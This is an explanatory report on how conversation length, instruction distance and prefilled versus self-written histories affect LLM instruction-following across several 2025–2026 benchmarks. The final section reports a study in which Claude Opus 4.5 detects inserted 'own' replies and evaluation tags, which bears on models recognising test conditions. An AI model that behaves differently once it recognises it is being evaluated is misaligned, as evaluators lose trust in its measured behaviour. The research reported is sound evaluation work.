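A customer phoning the online clothing shop might interrupt the assistant to correct an email address, and the assistant would then have to continue from where it left off. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well voice models do this in structured tasks such as scheduling appointments or processing insurance claims. It uses 45 simulated conversations with 428 interruptions. Other language models wrote the whole conversation up to each interruption, and the tested model supplied only the next reply.

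A judge compared each model's reply with GPT-4o Audio's reply to the same conversation and decided which better advanced the task. For each of the other 26 model configurations, the researchers estimated how its chance of winning changed with the number of user messages so far. It fell for 24 of them, all except OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2.

The average slope was −0.030 log-odds per turn, so a model that wins half of its comparisons at the start would win about 43% of them ten turns later. Open models declined faster, with an average slope of −0.053, which would take them from 50% to 37% over ten turns. Closed models had a slope of −0.016 and would fall to 46%. *ComplexIF*, by contrast, measured a change of +0.53 points per turn in its text conversations of 4 to 10 turns, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

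The *IHBench* slopes are not directly comparable with *SEQUOR*'s drops because the slopes measure how models perform relative to GPT-4o Audio. If GPT-4o Audio also gets worse in long conversations, the other models decline more than their slopes suggest. If it gets better, they may not decline at all.

The 24 negative slopes are also weaker evidence about late turns than they may seem, because only 49 of the 428 interruptions occur after the first 15 user messages and every model faced the same ones. If those few happened to suit GPT-4o Audio, nearly all the slopes would be negative for that reason alone. Salimi and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for the average slope, but their test treats the models as independent, so it doesn't account for this possibility. The gap between open and closed models is harder to explain this way, though the late interruptions could also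 have been unusually difficult for the weaker models.

### Current frontier models

*SEQUOR* came out before the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The newest model in its curves is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, fast model from the spring. Several leaderboards test newer or more powerful models, but they don't measure how compliance changes as conversations get longer.

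The closest evidence on frontier models comes from Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led with 75.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro with 69.2%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in *SEQUOR*, scored 60.6%, so it was well short of the frontier even then. The leaders would probably also lose fewer than 10 points over 50 turns with a single constraint, but *MultiChallenge* can't confirm this because it scores only the final reply in each conversation, and its conversations last around 10 turns.

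Its percentages are not ordinary compliance rates either. Only one of its four categories tests whether a model keeps to instructions from the first turn. The others cover remembering what the user said, editing a text through several versions, and staying consistent with earlier replies. Scale Labs also kept only the test conversations in which at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed. A model that scores 75% on these conversations could succeed much more often in everyday use.

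*One Battle After Another* (Jia et al., 2026) let each conversation run until a simulated user lost patience with the model. It found that differences between models became clearer as conversations got longer, which is a reason not to rely on short tests when choosing a model for long conversations. GPT-5 did best, with a stability score of 66.4%, 5.6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are now at least a generation behind.

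Broader leaderboards include recent models but now focus on other skills. The main index in the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, but none of its tests measures whether a model follows instructions through a long conversation. IFBench, an instruction-following test that uses single-turn prompts, appears only among the additional evaluations. The leaderboards that accompany Surge AI's *DAYJOB* include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Their nearest equivalent, "Long-Context Agentic Instruction Following", tests agents working through long material rather than whether models keep to a user's standing instructions over dozens of turns.

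None of these scores measures how often a model still follows a turn-1 instruction in turn 50, which is what an operator needs to know before using one of these models in a long-running chat. The code and data for *SEQUOR* are public, so the operator could run the test on a current model, preferably with their own rules as the constraints.

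## How can an experiment separate length from everything that changes with it?

When a model follows an instruction in turn 10 and breaks it in turn 40, the length of the conversation is only one possible cause. By turn 40 the input is thousands of tokens longer, but the instruction is also further back, the user may have added other instructions or changed the subject, and the transcript may contain the model's own mistakes. To show that length caused the failure, an experiment has to change the length and keep everything else the same.

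### What grows along with the conversation

| What grows | How to hold it fixed | How to vary it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | test at the same turn number | divide the same amount of text into more or fewer turns |
| Tokens | cut or pad the filler to the same token count | use longer messages in the same number of turns |
| Instruction distance | give the instruction the same number of turns before the test | move the instruction and leave the other text alone |
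| Number of constraints | keep one list throughout | add constraints without adding turns |
| Topic changes | stay on one subject | replace some of the filler with text on other subjects |
| The model's own errors | prefill the earlier replies with correct ones | plant a known number of errors in the prefilled replies |

The final question has to stay the same too, which is why Li and colleagues used a fixed probe question.

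Evaluators can't vary everything in the table independently, because

$$\text{conversation length} = \text{turns before the instruction} + \text{instruction distance}$$

If researchers test an instruction in turn 40 of a conversation, moving it from turn 1 to turn 20 reduces its distance from the test from 39 turns to 20, but also puts 19 turns before it. If the instruction always comes in turn 1, as in *SEQUOR*'s tests with a constant set of constraints, each added turn increases conversation length and distance by the same amount, so no statistical analysis can separate their effects.

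### A small design

Suppose the online shop wants to know why its assistant stops writing prices correctly. The customer asks it to write every price with the euro sign and two decimals, and in the last turn asks what the coat costs. The other turns are filler about sizes, wool and delivery. None contains a price, so no earlier reply sets an example by following or breaking the rule. The evaluator writes the filler in advance, with 150 tokens per turn, and adds the instruction to one of the customer's messages. Conversations of the same length therefore differ only in where the instruction appears.

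The compliance rates in this table are invented:

| Tested in | Instruction in | Conversation length | Instruction distance | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn 10 | turn 1 | 9 turns, 1,350 tokens | 9 turns | 95% |
| turn 10 | turn 5 | 9 turns, 1,350 tokens | 5 turns | 95% |
| turn 10 | turn 9 | 9 turns, 1,350 tokens | 1 turn | 96% |
| turn 40 | turn 1 | 39 turns, 5,850 tokens | 39 turns | 80% |
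| turn 40 | turn 20 | 39 turns, 5,850 tokens | 20 turns | 87% |
| turn 40 | turn 39 | 39 turns, 5,850 tokens | 1 turn | 94% |

When the instruction is given in turn 1, compliance falls by 15 points between tests in turn 10 and turn 40, but both the conversation's length and the distance from the instruction increase between those tests. When the instruction comes just before the test, the distance is the same in both conversations, so the fall from 96% to 94% is the effect of length on a fresh instruction. Among conversations tested in turn 40, length is constant, so the gap between 94% with a fresh instruction and 80% with one given in turn 1 is the effect of distance. That gap is 14 points, compared with 1 point in turn 10. The 15-point fall therefore consists of 2 points from length and 13 from the increase in the effect of distance.

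In this case the shop could fix most of the problem by repeating the instruction every few turns. If all three versions had scored 80% in turn 40, repeating the instruction would not help. The versions with the instruction in the middle show whether compliance fades gradually, as it does here, or drops as soon as other messages follow the instruction.

Another version of the experiment would separate the effect of the number of turns from that of the number of tokens. If the evaluator tests the model in turn 10 but makes each earlier filler turn 650 tokens long, the model receives 5,850 tokens in only nine turns.

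Detecting small effects requires many conversations. To distinguish 96% from 94% with the usual 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 950 conversations for each version. Each of *SEQUOR*'s test sets has 200. With that many for each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points.

*SEQUOR*'s Replace test is the closest existing experiment to the comparison of fresh instructions. In that test, models did about as well with a new constraint in turn 41 as in turn 1.

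### No detectable effect between 4 and 10 turns

*ComplexIF* varied the number of turns and the number of constraints separately. The researchers took requests from existing datasets, removed any format requirements and had a language model plan conversations about them, each with four to ten user messages. They then added one to three constraints to these messages, always placing the first constraint in the first message and any others in later ones. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies, and each of the 14 tested models wrote only the final reply. The analysis of length uses the 1,245 tasks whose constraints a program can check, 177 or 178 for each conversation length.

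On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints they satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%, so the pass rate fell because a task passes only if the model meets every constraint, not because individual constraints became harder. The benchmark's judged tasks, which cover matters such as tone and audience, showed the same pattern. The pass rate fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20, while models met between 84% and 93% of the individual criteria.

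Length made no detectable difference. The estimated change was +0.53 points per turn (standard error 0.46, 95% interval about −0.4 to +1.4). Over the six turns between the shortest and longest conversations, that interval corresponds to anything from a 2-point fall to a 9-point rise. The slope was also close to zero when tasks with one, two and three constraints were analysed separately. By contrast, turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

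Instruction distance had no clear effect either. Models satisfied constraints from turn 1 as often as those given just before the final reply. The researchers acknowledge that distance and length are identical for the first constraint in each task, so they also analyzed later constraints separately and again found no consistent decline.

Many of the tasks were too hard to reveal a length effect. In this analysis, 36% of the tasks were not solved by any of the 14 models, so longer conversations could not make the results on them worse. For example, the Claude and open models failed all 369 attempts at a constraint that calls for a story of 26 sentences beginning with the letters A to Z in order.

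### Why the two benchmarks disagree

| | *ComplexIF* | *SEQUOR* |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | 4 to 10 turns | 50 turns |
| Author of the earlier replies | GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 | the tested model |
| Constraints | difficult format rules, checked by programs | requests from real chats, checked by a judge |
| Models | 14, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
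| Effect of length | none detected | average fall of 26 points with one constraint |

The difference in range may explain much of the disagreement. If *SEQUOR*'s average fall of 26 points were spread evenly over 49 turns, it would amount to about 3 points over six turns, slightly more than *ComplexIF*'s results allow. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's fall of 10.5 points would shrink to 1.3, which *ComplexIF* could easily have missed. The decline may not be even, though, and could begin after turn 10. *ComplexIF*'s models also passed only about a quarter of the tasks, so their scores had less room to fall.

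Results could also depend on whether the tested model wrote the earlier replies itself. In *SEQUOR*, a model's mistakes stay in the transcript and may lead to more. Robinette and colleagues found far lower compliance after prefilled replies that broke the instruction. In *ComplexIF*, the tested models are given replies written by strong models instead, and in the paper's printed example, all of those replies follow the rules.

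The type of constraint affects what a failure means. Most models can write two paragraphs when asked, so one that stops doing it in turn 40 has probably neglected the request. A model that can't begin each sentence with the last word of the previous one will fail however long the conversation is.

The choice of models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both studies tested GPT-oss-120B and its performance still declined sharply in *SEQUOR*. Its context window may have contributed to that decline.

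*ComplexIF*'s software can set the number of turns independently of the number of constraints, so researchers could create 50-turn conversations and let the tested models write all the replies in half of them. This would show whether the range of conversation lengths or who writes the replies matters more.

### Could the choice of tasks hide a length effect?

Before testing any models, *ComplexIF* used GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 to write up to eight final replies for each task, and kept the task only if at least one reply satisfied every constraint. This shows that the tasks are solvable. The filter may also have removed the conversations in which length does the most harm, but this is an inference from the design, not a finding of the paper.

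Suppose the strong model solves a task in 10% of attempts after four turns but 5% after ten. Its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, for the short version and $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, for the long one. More long versions would be thrown out, and those that remained would be unusually easy. The researchers later evened out the number of tasks at each length, which would hide how many more long versions had been thrown out.

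The selection could hide only some of the effect of length. If a long conversation makes a weak model fail but not GPT-5.4, the task stays in the benchmark and the weak model's failures count. The selection didn't hide the effect of adding constraints, although it probably removed many of the hardest combinations. A simple check would be to compare the share of candidate tasks kept at each length. A better design would select tasks in their shortest form and lengthen them afterwards.

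Ye and colleagues follow part of that procedure in *Hy-MultiTurn*. They fix the correct answer and the scoring criteria first, then insert between 5 and more than 40 irrelevant turns. An audit rejects any inserted turn that would change or reveal the answer. In one task about livestreaming, the answer depends on an early remark that the user is in seventh grade, so no later turn may imply that the user is an adult.

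The same scoring criteria therefore apply with and without the filler, so running both versions would measure the harm it does. But Ye and colleagues chose their 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates after adding the filler, partly for their difficulty. This could have the opposite effect to *ComplexIF*'s selection, because it favours tasks in which the filler does unusual damage. Measuring the typical effect would require comparing both versions of all the candidates.

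### Splitting one task over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either in one message or split across several. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. A simulated user then reveals the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time.

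Across six kinds of task, models scored on average 39% lower when the task was split, relative to their scores on the original. The researchers tried two further versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using four kinds of task with programming, databases, tool use and arithmetic:

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Pieces rejoined as a list in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
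| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all the pieces | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Each message repeats all the pieces so far | 65.3% | 61.8% |

Rejoining the pieces lowers the score by only about 2 points compared with the original, so the rewording did little harm. Spreading the same pieces over several messages lowers GPT-4o's score by another 32 points. If the user repeats everything in a final message, GPT-4o recovers more than half of that loss, though part of the gain may come from having one more attempt. It still scores 14 points lower than it does on the rejoined list. Since the user's last message contains all the information in both cases, the remaining loss must come from the conversation before it.

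Laban and colleagues found that models often give a complete answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their guesses. In the snowball task, a model that answers the first message has to invent Jay's speed because the user hasn't mentioned it, not because the model has forgotten it. A standing instruction, by contrast, is complete as soon as the user gives it.

A further experiment also points to missing information as the cause. 31 tasks were each split across one to eight messages and given to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two messages, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. If forgetting were the main problem, eight messages should have done much more harm than two.

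The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model still writes prices correctly in turn 40, but it shows how an early mistake can spoil a later answer even after the user has supplied everything the model needs.

### The same number of turns with different content

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of these tasks to compare different kinds of extra conversation. In one, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, so the answer is $300. Before revealing the weight and price, the user does one of four things:

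- continues with the task
- asks two clarifying questions about the number of bags
- suggests 2 bags instead, then rejects the idea
- makes the same suggestion and accepts it, which changes the answer to $150

Eight models averaged 91.7% when they received the whole task at once and 55.4% when they received it in parts without interruption. Adding two clarifying questions lowered the second average to 51.0%, and adding a rejected change lowered it to 47.4%. Each type of interruption added two user messages, so the number of turns can't explain the 3.6-point difference between them.

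The researchers also put the rejected change into a single message with the whole task. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, nearly as much as the 8.1 points in conversation. The rejected change therefore lowers accuracy even when there are no earlier turns. In the conversations, 60% of the new errors after a rejected change contained the rejected content. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna calculated a worker's earnings using a pay rate the user had just rejected.

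The difference grew with more interruptions. The average accuracy of four models was 8.1 points lower after four pairs of clarifying questions than without any interruption, and 20.8 points lower after four rejected changes. Both kinds of interruption again added the same number of turns, so at least 12 points of the larger fall came from what the user said or how the models responded to it.

The 8.1 points don't isolate the effect of length either. The user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation before giving the weight and price, which may lead a model to start guessing. The interruptions also increase the distance between the first piece of information and the final answer.

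The test itself may also explain part of the large gap between one message and many. When the 107 database tasks were split across several messages, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved 45 or 46 of them. In a single message, they scored between 93% and 99%. Such different models are unlikely to lose track of a conversation to almost exactly the same degree. More plausibly, the split format makes many of the database tasks nearly impossible. Chen and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of interruption are more trustworthy, because both conditions use the split format.

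### Is any filler neutral?

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested three small models on 999 yes-or-no questions. Each question came either alone or as the last message in a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". The final message repeated the permitted answers, so the models didn't need to remember an earlier instruction.

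The researchers tested three models with four kinds of filler: requests to confirm how the model would answer, questions on the same subject, questions about invented terms, and questions that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. As conversations grew longer, the balance of correct to incorrect answers improved in eight of the 12 combinations of model and filler and showed no significant change in three. It worsened only for Qwen2.5-7B with the misleading filler, where the model also became less likely to say "I don't know".

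These results contradict a simple rule that longer conversations make models less accurate, but they don't isolate length, because Neergaard and colleagues changed the strength of the filler along with its length. They intended the confirmation requests to test length alone, but the requests include promises not to guess and to rely on widely accepted facts, so longer conversations contain more advice on how to answer. Longer misleading conversations also contain more misleading messages.

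Irrelevant text can cause errors for reasons other than the length it adds. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. When each new record came with a block of irrelevant text, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The block made the input at step 100 only about 14% longer, and the runs without it soon grew past that size without a counting error. The total number of tokens therefore can't explain the failure. The cause could be the block's content or its position between the last correct count and the place where the model had to write the next one.

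In a follow-up with the irrelevant blocks in place, 15 of 20 runs had a counting error, but none did when a reminder of the exact count came before each message. The reminder also worked better than a control of neutral text of the same length, so the benefit came from the information in the reminder.

An experiment can use blank filler to lengthen the input without adding content. Serval cites Du and colleagues (2025) for the finding that a longer input can harm performance even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly. According to Serval, the harm remained when the extra text was whitespace or masked tokens, which the model can't read. This is stronger evidence that length itself does harm than any test with ordinary filler. But the finding is about the number of tokens, and a conversation also has turns, with two speakers and earlier replies.

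In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) tested the conversational format more directly by giving eight models the same travel problems and data either in one message or at the end of a conversation with fixed earlier turns. In one problem, the model has to find the last train that arrives before sunset. The models did worse in the conversation, even though they had all the data and hadn't written any of the earlier replies.

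The conversation also made the model a travel assistant and gave it tools for looking things up. Kartáč and colleagues therefore ran further tests to separate the effects of these features, and attributed most of the gap to the several turns. Their problems test reasoning about prices, times and distances, so a model can fail them while still following every standing instruction.

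## Should the earlier turns be written in advance or by the model under test?

Evaluators can write all the earlier turns of a test conversation in advance, script only the user's messages and let the tested model reply, or have a simulated user talk with the model live. The choice can change a model's score by more than ten points, and it affects some models much more than others.

### Three designs

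| Design | What every model shares | What the test loses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything prefilled | every word before the tested reply | the model's own mistakes and habits | *ComplexIF*, Robinette and colleagues |
| User messages scripted, replies generated | the user's messages | a user who reacts to the replies | *SEQUOR*, *Multi-IF* |
| Both sides live | the simulated user's instructions | identical conversations | Li and colleagues, *One Battle After Another* |

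With a fully prefilled history, the online shop's evaluator writes the first 23 turns about coats, scarves and wool, and each model writes only the reply in turn 24. All models receive the same text, so any difference between their replies comes from the models or from chance. But the test can't measure how well a model would do in turn 24 after writing the first 23 replies itself.

If the evaluator scripts only the customer's messages, the model's own replies enter the conversation, but the customer can't respond to them. For example, if the model answers a question about returns by asking which country the customer lives in, the scripted customer ignores this and asks about scarves. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a test assumes the conversation will take a certain path and penalises models that leave it. *SEQUOR*'s self-contained questions avoid this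 problem, but they can't test whether a model keeps to its own earlier answers.

A live simulated user can name the country or complain about a price given in dollars, but no two models have the same conversation. If one model's replies lead the user to ask for three prices and another's lead it to ask for ten, the second model has more chances to break the euro rule. The simulated user may also make mistakes, such as forgetting to ask for the price in the last turn. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that these errors can obscure how well the tested model performs.

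### Why write everything in advance?

The main reason to write the earlier turns in advance is to control what they contain. Separating the effect of conversation length from the effect of distance from the instruction requires identical filler, which a model won't produce if it writes new replies each time. Evaluators also have to write in the mistakes if they want to test how four badly formatted prices affect the format of the fifth, because a model can't be relied on to make exactly four mistakes.

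Using the same earlier turns for every model also reduces noise. If a model writes its own replies, a chance mistake in turn 5 changes the rest of the conversation, so two runs of the same model can diverge widely. This is one reason Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write the earlier replies for every model they tested in *TURNWISE*.

Prefilled histories can also be much cheaper. In the shop example, generating only the reply in turn 24 takes 3,680 input tokens. If the model writes all 24 replies, each request repeats everything before it, for a total of 46,920 input tokens, almost 13 times as many. There is no saving if the evaluator scores every turn, because that takes 24 requests in either design. Ye and colleagues' *Hy-MultiTurn* benchmark scores only the final reply, but the models write their own histories in four of its six kinds of task. Ye and colleagues say the cost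 limited how many models and tasks they could include.

### Why let the model write its own replies?

In real use, a model receives its own earlier replies, including the bad ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether errors in those replies lead to more errors.

Each model had a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect in turn 1, but even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

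A constant error rate could produce that result too, but accuracy in individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Either the growing input or the model's own errors could have caused the decline. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with prefilled ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy in turn 100.

A reply counts as correct if it adds the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total is wrong. For example, if the history gives 40 where the true total is 37, and the next number is 12, then 52 counts as correct.

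Conversation length and earlier errors both reduced accuracy. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse in turn 100 than at the start, which points to length. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a correct history, so length had little effect on them over 100 turns. But the more wrong replies the researchers put into the history, the less accurate the models became, including the very large ones.

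This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, can produce drift in one design and none in another. Suppose the chance that a reply breaks a rule is

$$0.05 + 0.8 \times (\text{share of earlier replies that broke it})$$

If the prefilled history always follows the rule, the share of earlier replies that break it is zero, and compliance stays at 95% however long the conversation runs. If the model writes its own replies, average compliance falls from 95% in turn 1 to 91% in turn 2, 86% in turn 10 and 83% in turn 50. These numbers are invented, and length itself has no effect on compliance in this example. An evaluator who prefills the history would still correctly report a stable model, while one who lets the model write its own replies would correctly report a drop of 12 points.

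With reasoning turned on, however, Qwen3 models were about as accurate in turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning text didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors had little effect. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that training these models by rewarding them for solving the task makes them less likely to continue a pattern just because it appears in the conversation.

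Other remedies worked less well. Models were still vulnerable when they reasoned step by step only because of the prompt, and telling models to recheck earlier answers gave mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped. That works for a running total, where the last reply contains everything the model needs, but in the online shop it would also remove a request the customer made in turn 1.

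Adding numbers is very different from serving customers. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published failures of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled it, depending on the benchmark, though they admit that such judgements are subjective. The closest evidence for standing instructions comes from Robinette and colleagues, who found lower compliance after rule-breaking replies. A model can redo a sum, but it has to notice a formatting mistake before it can correct it, and neither study shows whether reasoning would stop a model from copying its own bad formatting.

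### Does it matter who wrote the replies?

Ye and colleagues compared different histories directly. They ran 17 model configurations on three of *Hy-MultiTurn*'s six kinds of task. Each model took the tasks with its own earlier replies, with replies by GPT-5.5, and with the user's messages alone. The table shows the average score out of 100, with partial credit:

| Task | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages alone |
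|---|---|---|---|
| Remember an early remark | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Keep track of changing details | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back until conditions are met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In the memory tasks, such as the one about flowers for a home with a cat, GPT-5.5's replies helped because they tended to restate passing remarks as explicit conditions, for example that plants must be safe for pets. Without those replies, the input still mentioned the cat, but models often treated the final question as an ordinary request for flowers.

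The pattern reverses in tasks where details change, such as when a user raises a price by 50 and later puts it back to 99. Models scored 14 points higher with GPT-5.5's earlier replies in the conversation than with their own, but they scored almost as well when the earlier replies were left out. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the models' own replies, which contained outdated figures and half-finished plans, rather than from GPT-5.5's help.

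In the third kind of task, a model should refuse to draw up a plan, such as one for quarantining a batch of medicine, until a formal condition is met. Models often produced the plan too early, and on average it made little difference whether the earlier replies had been written in advance or by the model under test.

Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's replies raised the average over the three kinds of task by 13.9 points. But the average calculated from their figures for the separate tasks rises by only 7.5 points, from 54.0 to 61.5, so the printed average appears to be a mistake.

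Prefilling the earlier turns with a strong model's replies can also hide how far apart the tested models are. When each model wrote its own replies, GPT-5.5 scored 70.2 on the memory tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13.8. When both received prefilled GPT-5.5 replies, they scored 71.9 and 54.3, and the gap shrank from 56 points to 18. An operator who saw only the second comparison would greatly overestimate how well DeepSeek V4 Flash would do in a real conversation, where nobody restates the important facts for it.

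Individual models' scores are rough because each comes from one run and one judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.6 on the memory tasks with its own replies and 66.3 when GPT-5.5's replies replaced them. But with its own replies it averaged only 68.0 over three runs and three judges, so most of the 12-point drop could be due to chance.

### Nine models continue each other's conversations

GPT-5.5 was the only outside author in that comparison. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tried every combination of nine models. One model wrote all the replies except the last, and then the same model or another wrote the last. The researchers tested each combination on 200 conversations from *Multi-IF* and 200 from CoQA, a set of conversations in which the user asks questions about a passage of text. They used the first ten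 questions of each CoQA conversation.

They compared each result with the final model's result when it had written the earlier replies itself. Among the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a significant change on *Multi-IF* and 16 on CoQA, compared with about four expected by chance on each. The changes on *Multi-IF* ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose from 33.3% to 46.5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 42.9% to 35.4% when GPT-5-nano had written them.

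Of the 18 significant changes on *Multi-IF*, 16 were improvements, and 13 of those came from two final models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The improvements probably overstate how much the last reply improved, because the score covers the whole conversation, including how well the earlier model followed its instructions. A weak final model therefore scores higher when a better model handled the first two turns.

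CoQA gives a cleaner measure because only the last answer counts. Scores changed less there, by at most about 4.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the reference answer. The largest change was a drop for DeepSeek-V3.2 when GPT-5-nano had written the earlier replies. DeepSeek still had the passage with the answer in its input, so the drop wasn't caused by missing information. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes stays consistent with earlier answers, for example about which person "she" refers to, when it should go back to the passage.

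If another model's replies helped or harmed every model equally, a benchmark would still rank them correctly. To see whether this was the case, the researchers split the change $\Delta$ for each pair into parts:

$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mu + \alpha_A + \beta_B + \varepsilon_{A,B}$$

Here $A$ wrote the earlier replies, $B$ wrote the last one and $\mu$ is the average change. The term $\alpha_A$ measures how much $A$'s replies help or harm whichever model comes next, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But $\beta_B$ measures how $B$ responds to replies that aren't its own, so it can change the ranking models would have with their own replies. The remainder $\varepsilon_{A,B}$ is specific to the pair, so the ranking can also depend on which model wrote the earlier replies.

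For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5-nano by almost 10 points on *Multi-IF* when each model wrote its own earlier replies. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies for both, GPT-5-nano was 2 points ahead. That lead is too small to mean much with 200 conversations, but Haiku's clear advantage was gone.

The formula without the remainder predicted 70% of the variation between pairs on CoQA and 74% on *Multi-IF*, for pairs left out of the fit. However, models' $\beta$ values on the two benchmarks were only weakly correlated (about 0.2), so an evaluator can't measure a model's sensitivity once and use it to correct scores on every benchmark.

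A history written by another model is sometimes more realistic, because operators switch models mid-conversation when they upgrade or when their software falls back on another provider. If the online shop plans to do this, it should test the new model on conversations that the old model began.

### Two outside authors with almost the same effect

Graf and colleagues found a case in which it hardly mattered who wrote the earlier turns. Their conversations have up to eight user messages on related subjects, and a judge compares the tested model's last reply with a reply to the same message sent without the earlier turns. In one version, the tested model writes both replies. GPT-5 Chat's reply in the conversation won only 40% of these comparisons, so the conversation seems to have made its answers worse.

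To check whether weaker earlier replies would change the results, the researchers replaced the ones GPT-4 had written with replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and retested six versions of Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. No win rate changed by more than 2 points. The ranking stayed the same when the comparison replies came from GPT-4, and only the top two versions swapped places when each version was compared with itself.

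The likely reason is that every user message in *TURNWISE* makes sense on its own, so the model needs nothing from the earlier replies, and there are no standing instructions for those replies to break. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, by contrast, a wrong price in an earlier reply conflicts with the right one. The check also compared replies by two outside authors with each other, never with Olmo's own. It can't show how much of GPT-5 Chat's loss came from the conversation and how much from having to continue from GPT-4's replies.

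### Good examples can hide a decline

Prefilled replies can also change how scores develop over a conversation. For *CONFETTI*, people wrote both sides of 109 conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, for instance to book travel. At each point where the assistant had used a tool, the tested model received the correct conversation so far and had to produce the next tool call.

Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations. Alkhouli and colleagues suspect that the test's design inflates scores in later turns, because the correct earlier replies also serve as worked examples and longer conversations contain more of them. This is plausible but unproven, since they didn't repeat the test with the models' own replies, and only 25 of the 313 examples in this analysis came from conversations with more than ten user messages.

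The same effect could help explain why *ComplexIF*, which used earlier replies written by strong models, found no decline. In the online shop, 23 correctly written prices would show a model how to write the next one even if the rule no longer had any effect. Filler without prices avoids this but makes the test less like real conversations, in which the assistant quotes prices all the time.

### Can a model tell that it didn't write the replies?

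A prefilled history is a poor substitute for a real one if the model treats it differently from text it wrote itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, presented as the model's own, and let the model continue. Finally, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from somewhere else.

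Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how the researchers had inserted it, and never flagged text it had written itself. The rate was lowest when they inserted a complete earlier reply, the method closest to a prefilled history. With that method, the model also went back to its usual answer in 28% of cases without flagging anything.

Different factors led Opus 4.5 to flag an inserted reply and to abandon the reply's position. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold. The new style had little effect on whether Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer, which depended mostly on whether the text went against its preference. A model that returns to its usual answer may therefore just have a strong tendency to give that answer, without having recognised the text as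 foreign.

In some histories, the formatting revealed that the model under test hadn't written the earlier turns. In one of the researchers' tests with longer transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to messages by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason to think it hadn't written the messages, and the results changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags. Evaluators should therefore inspect the exact input the model receives, since such tags don't show up in an ordinary transcript.

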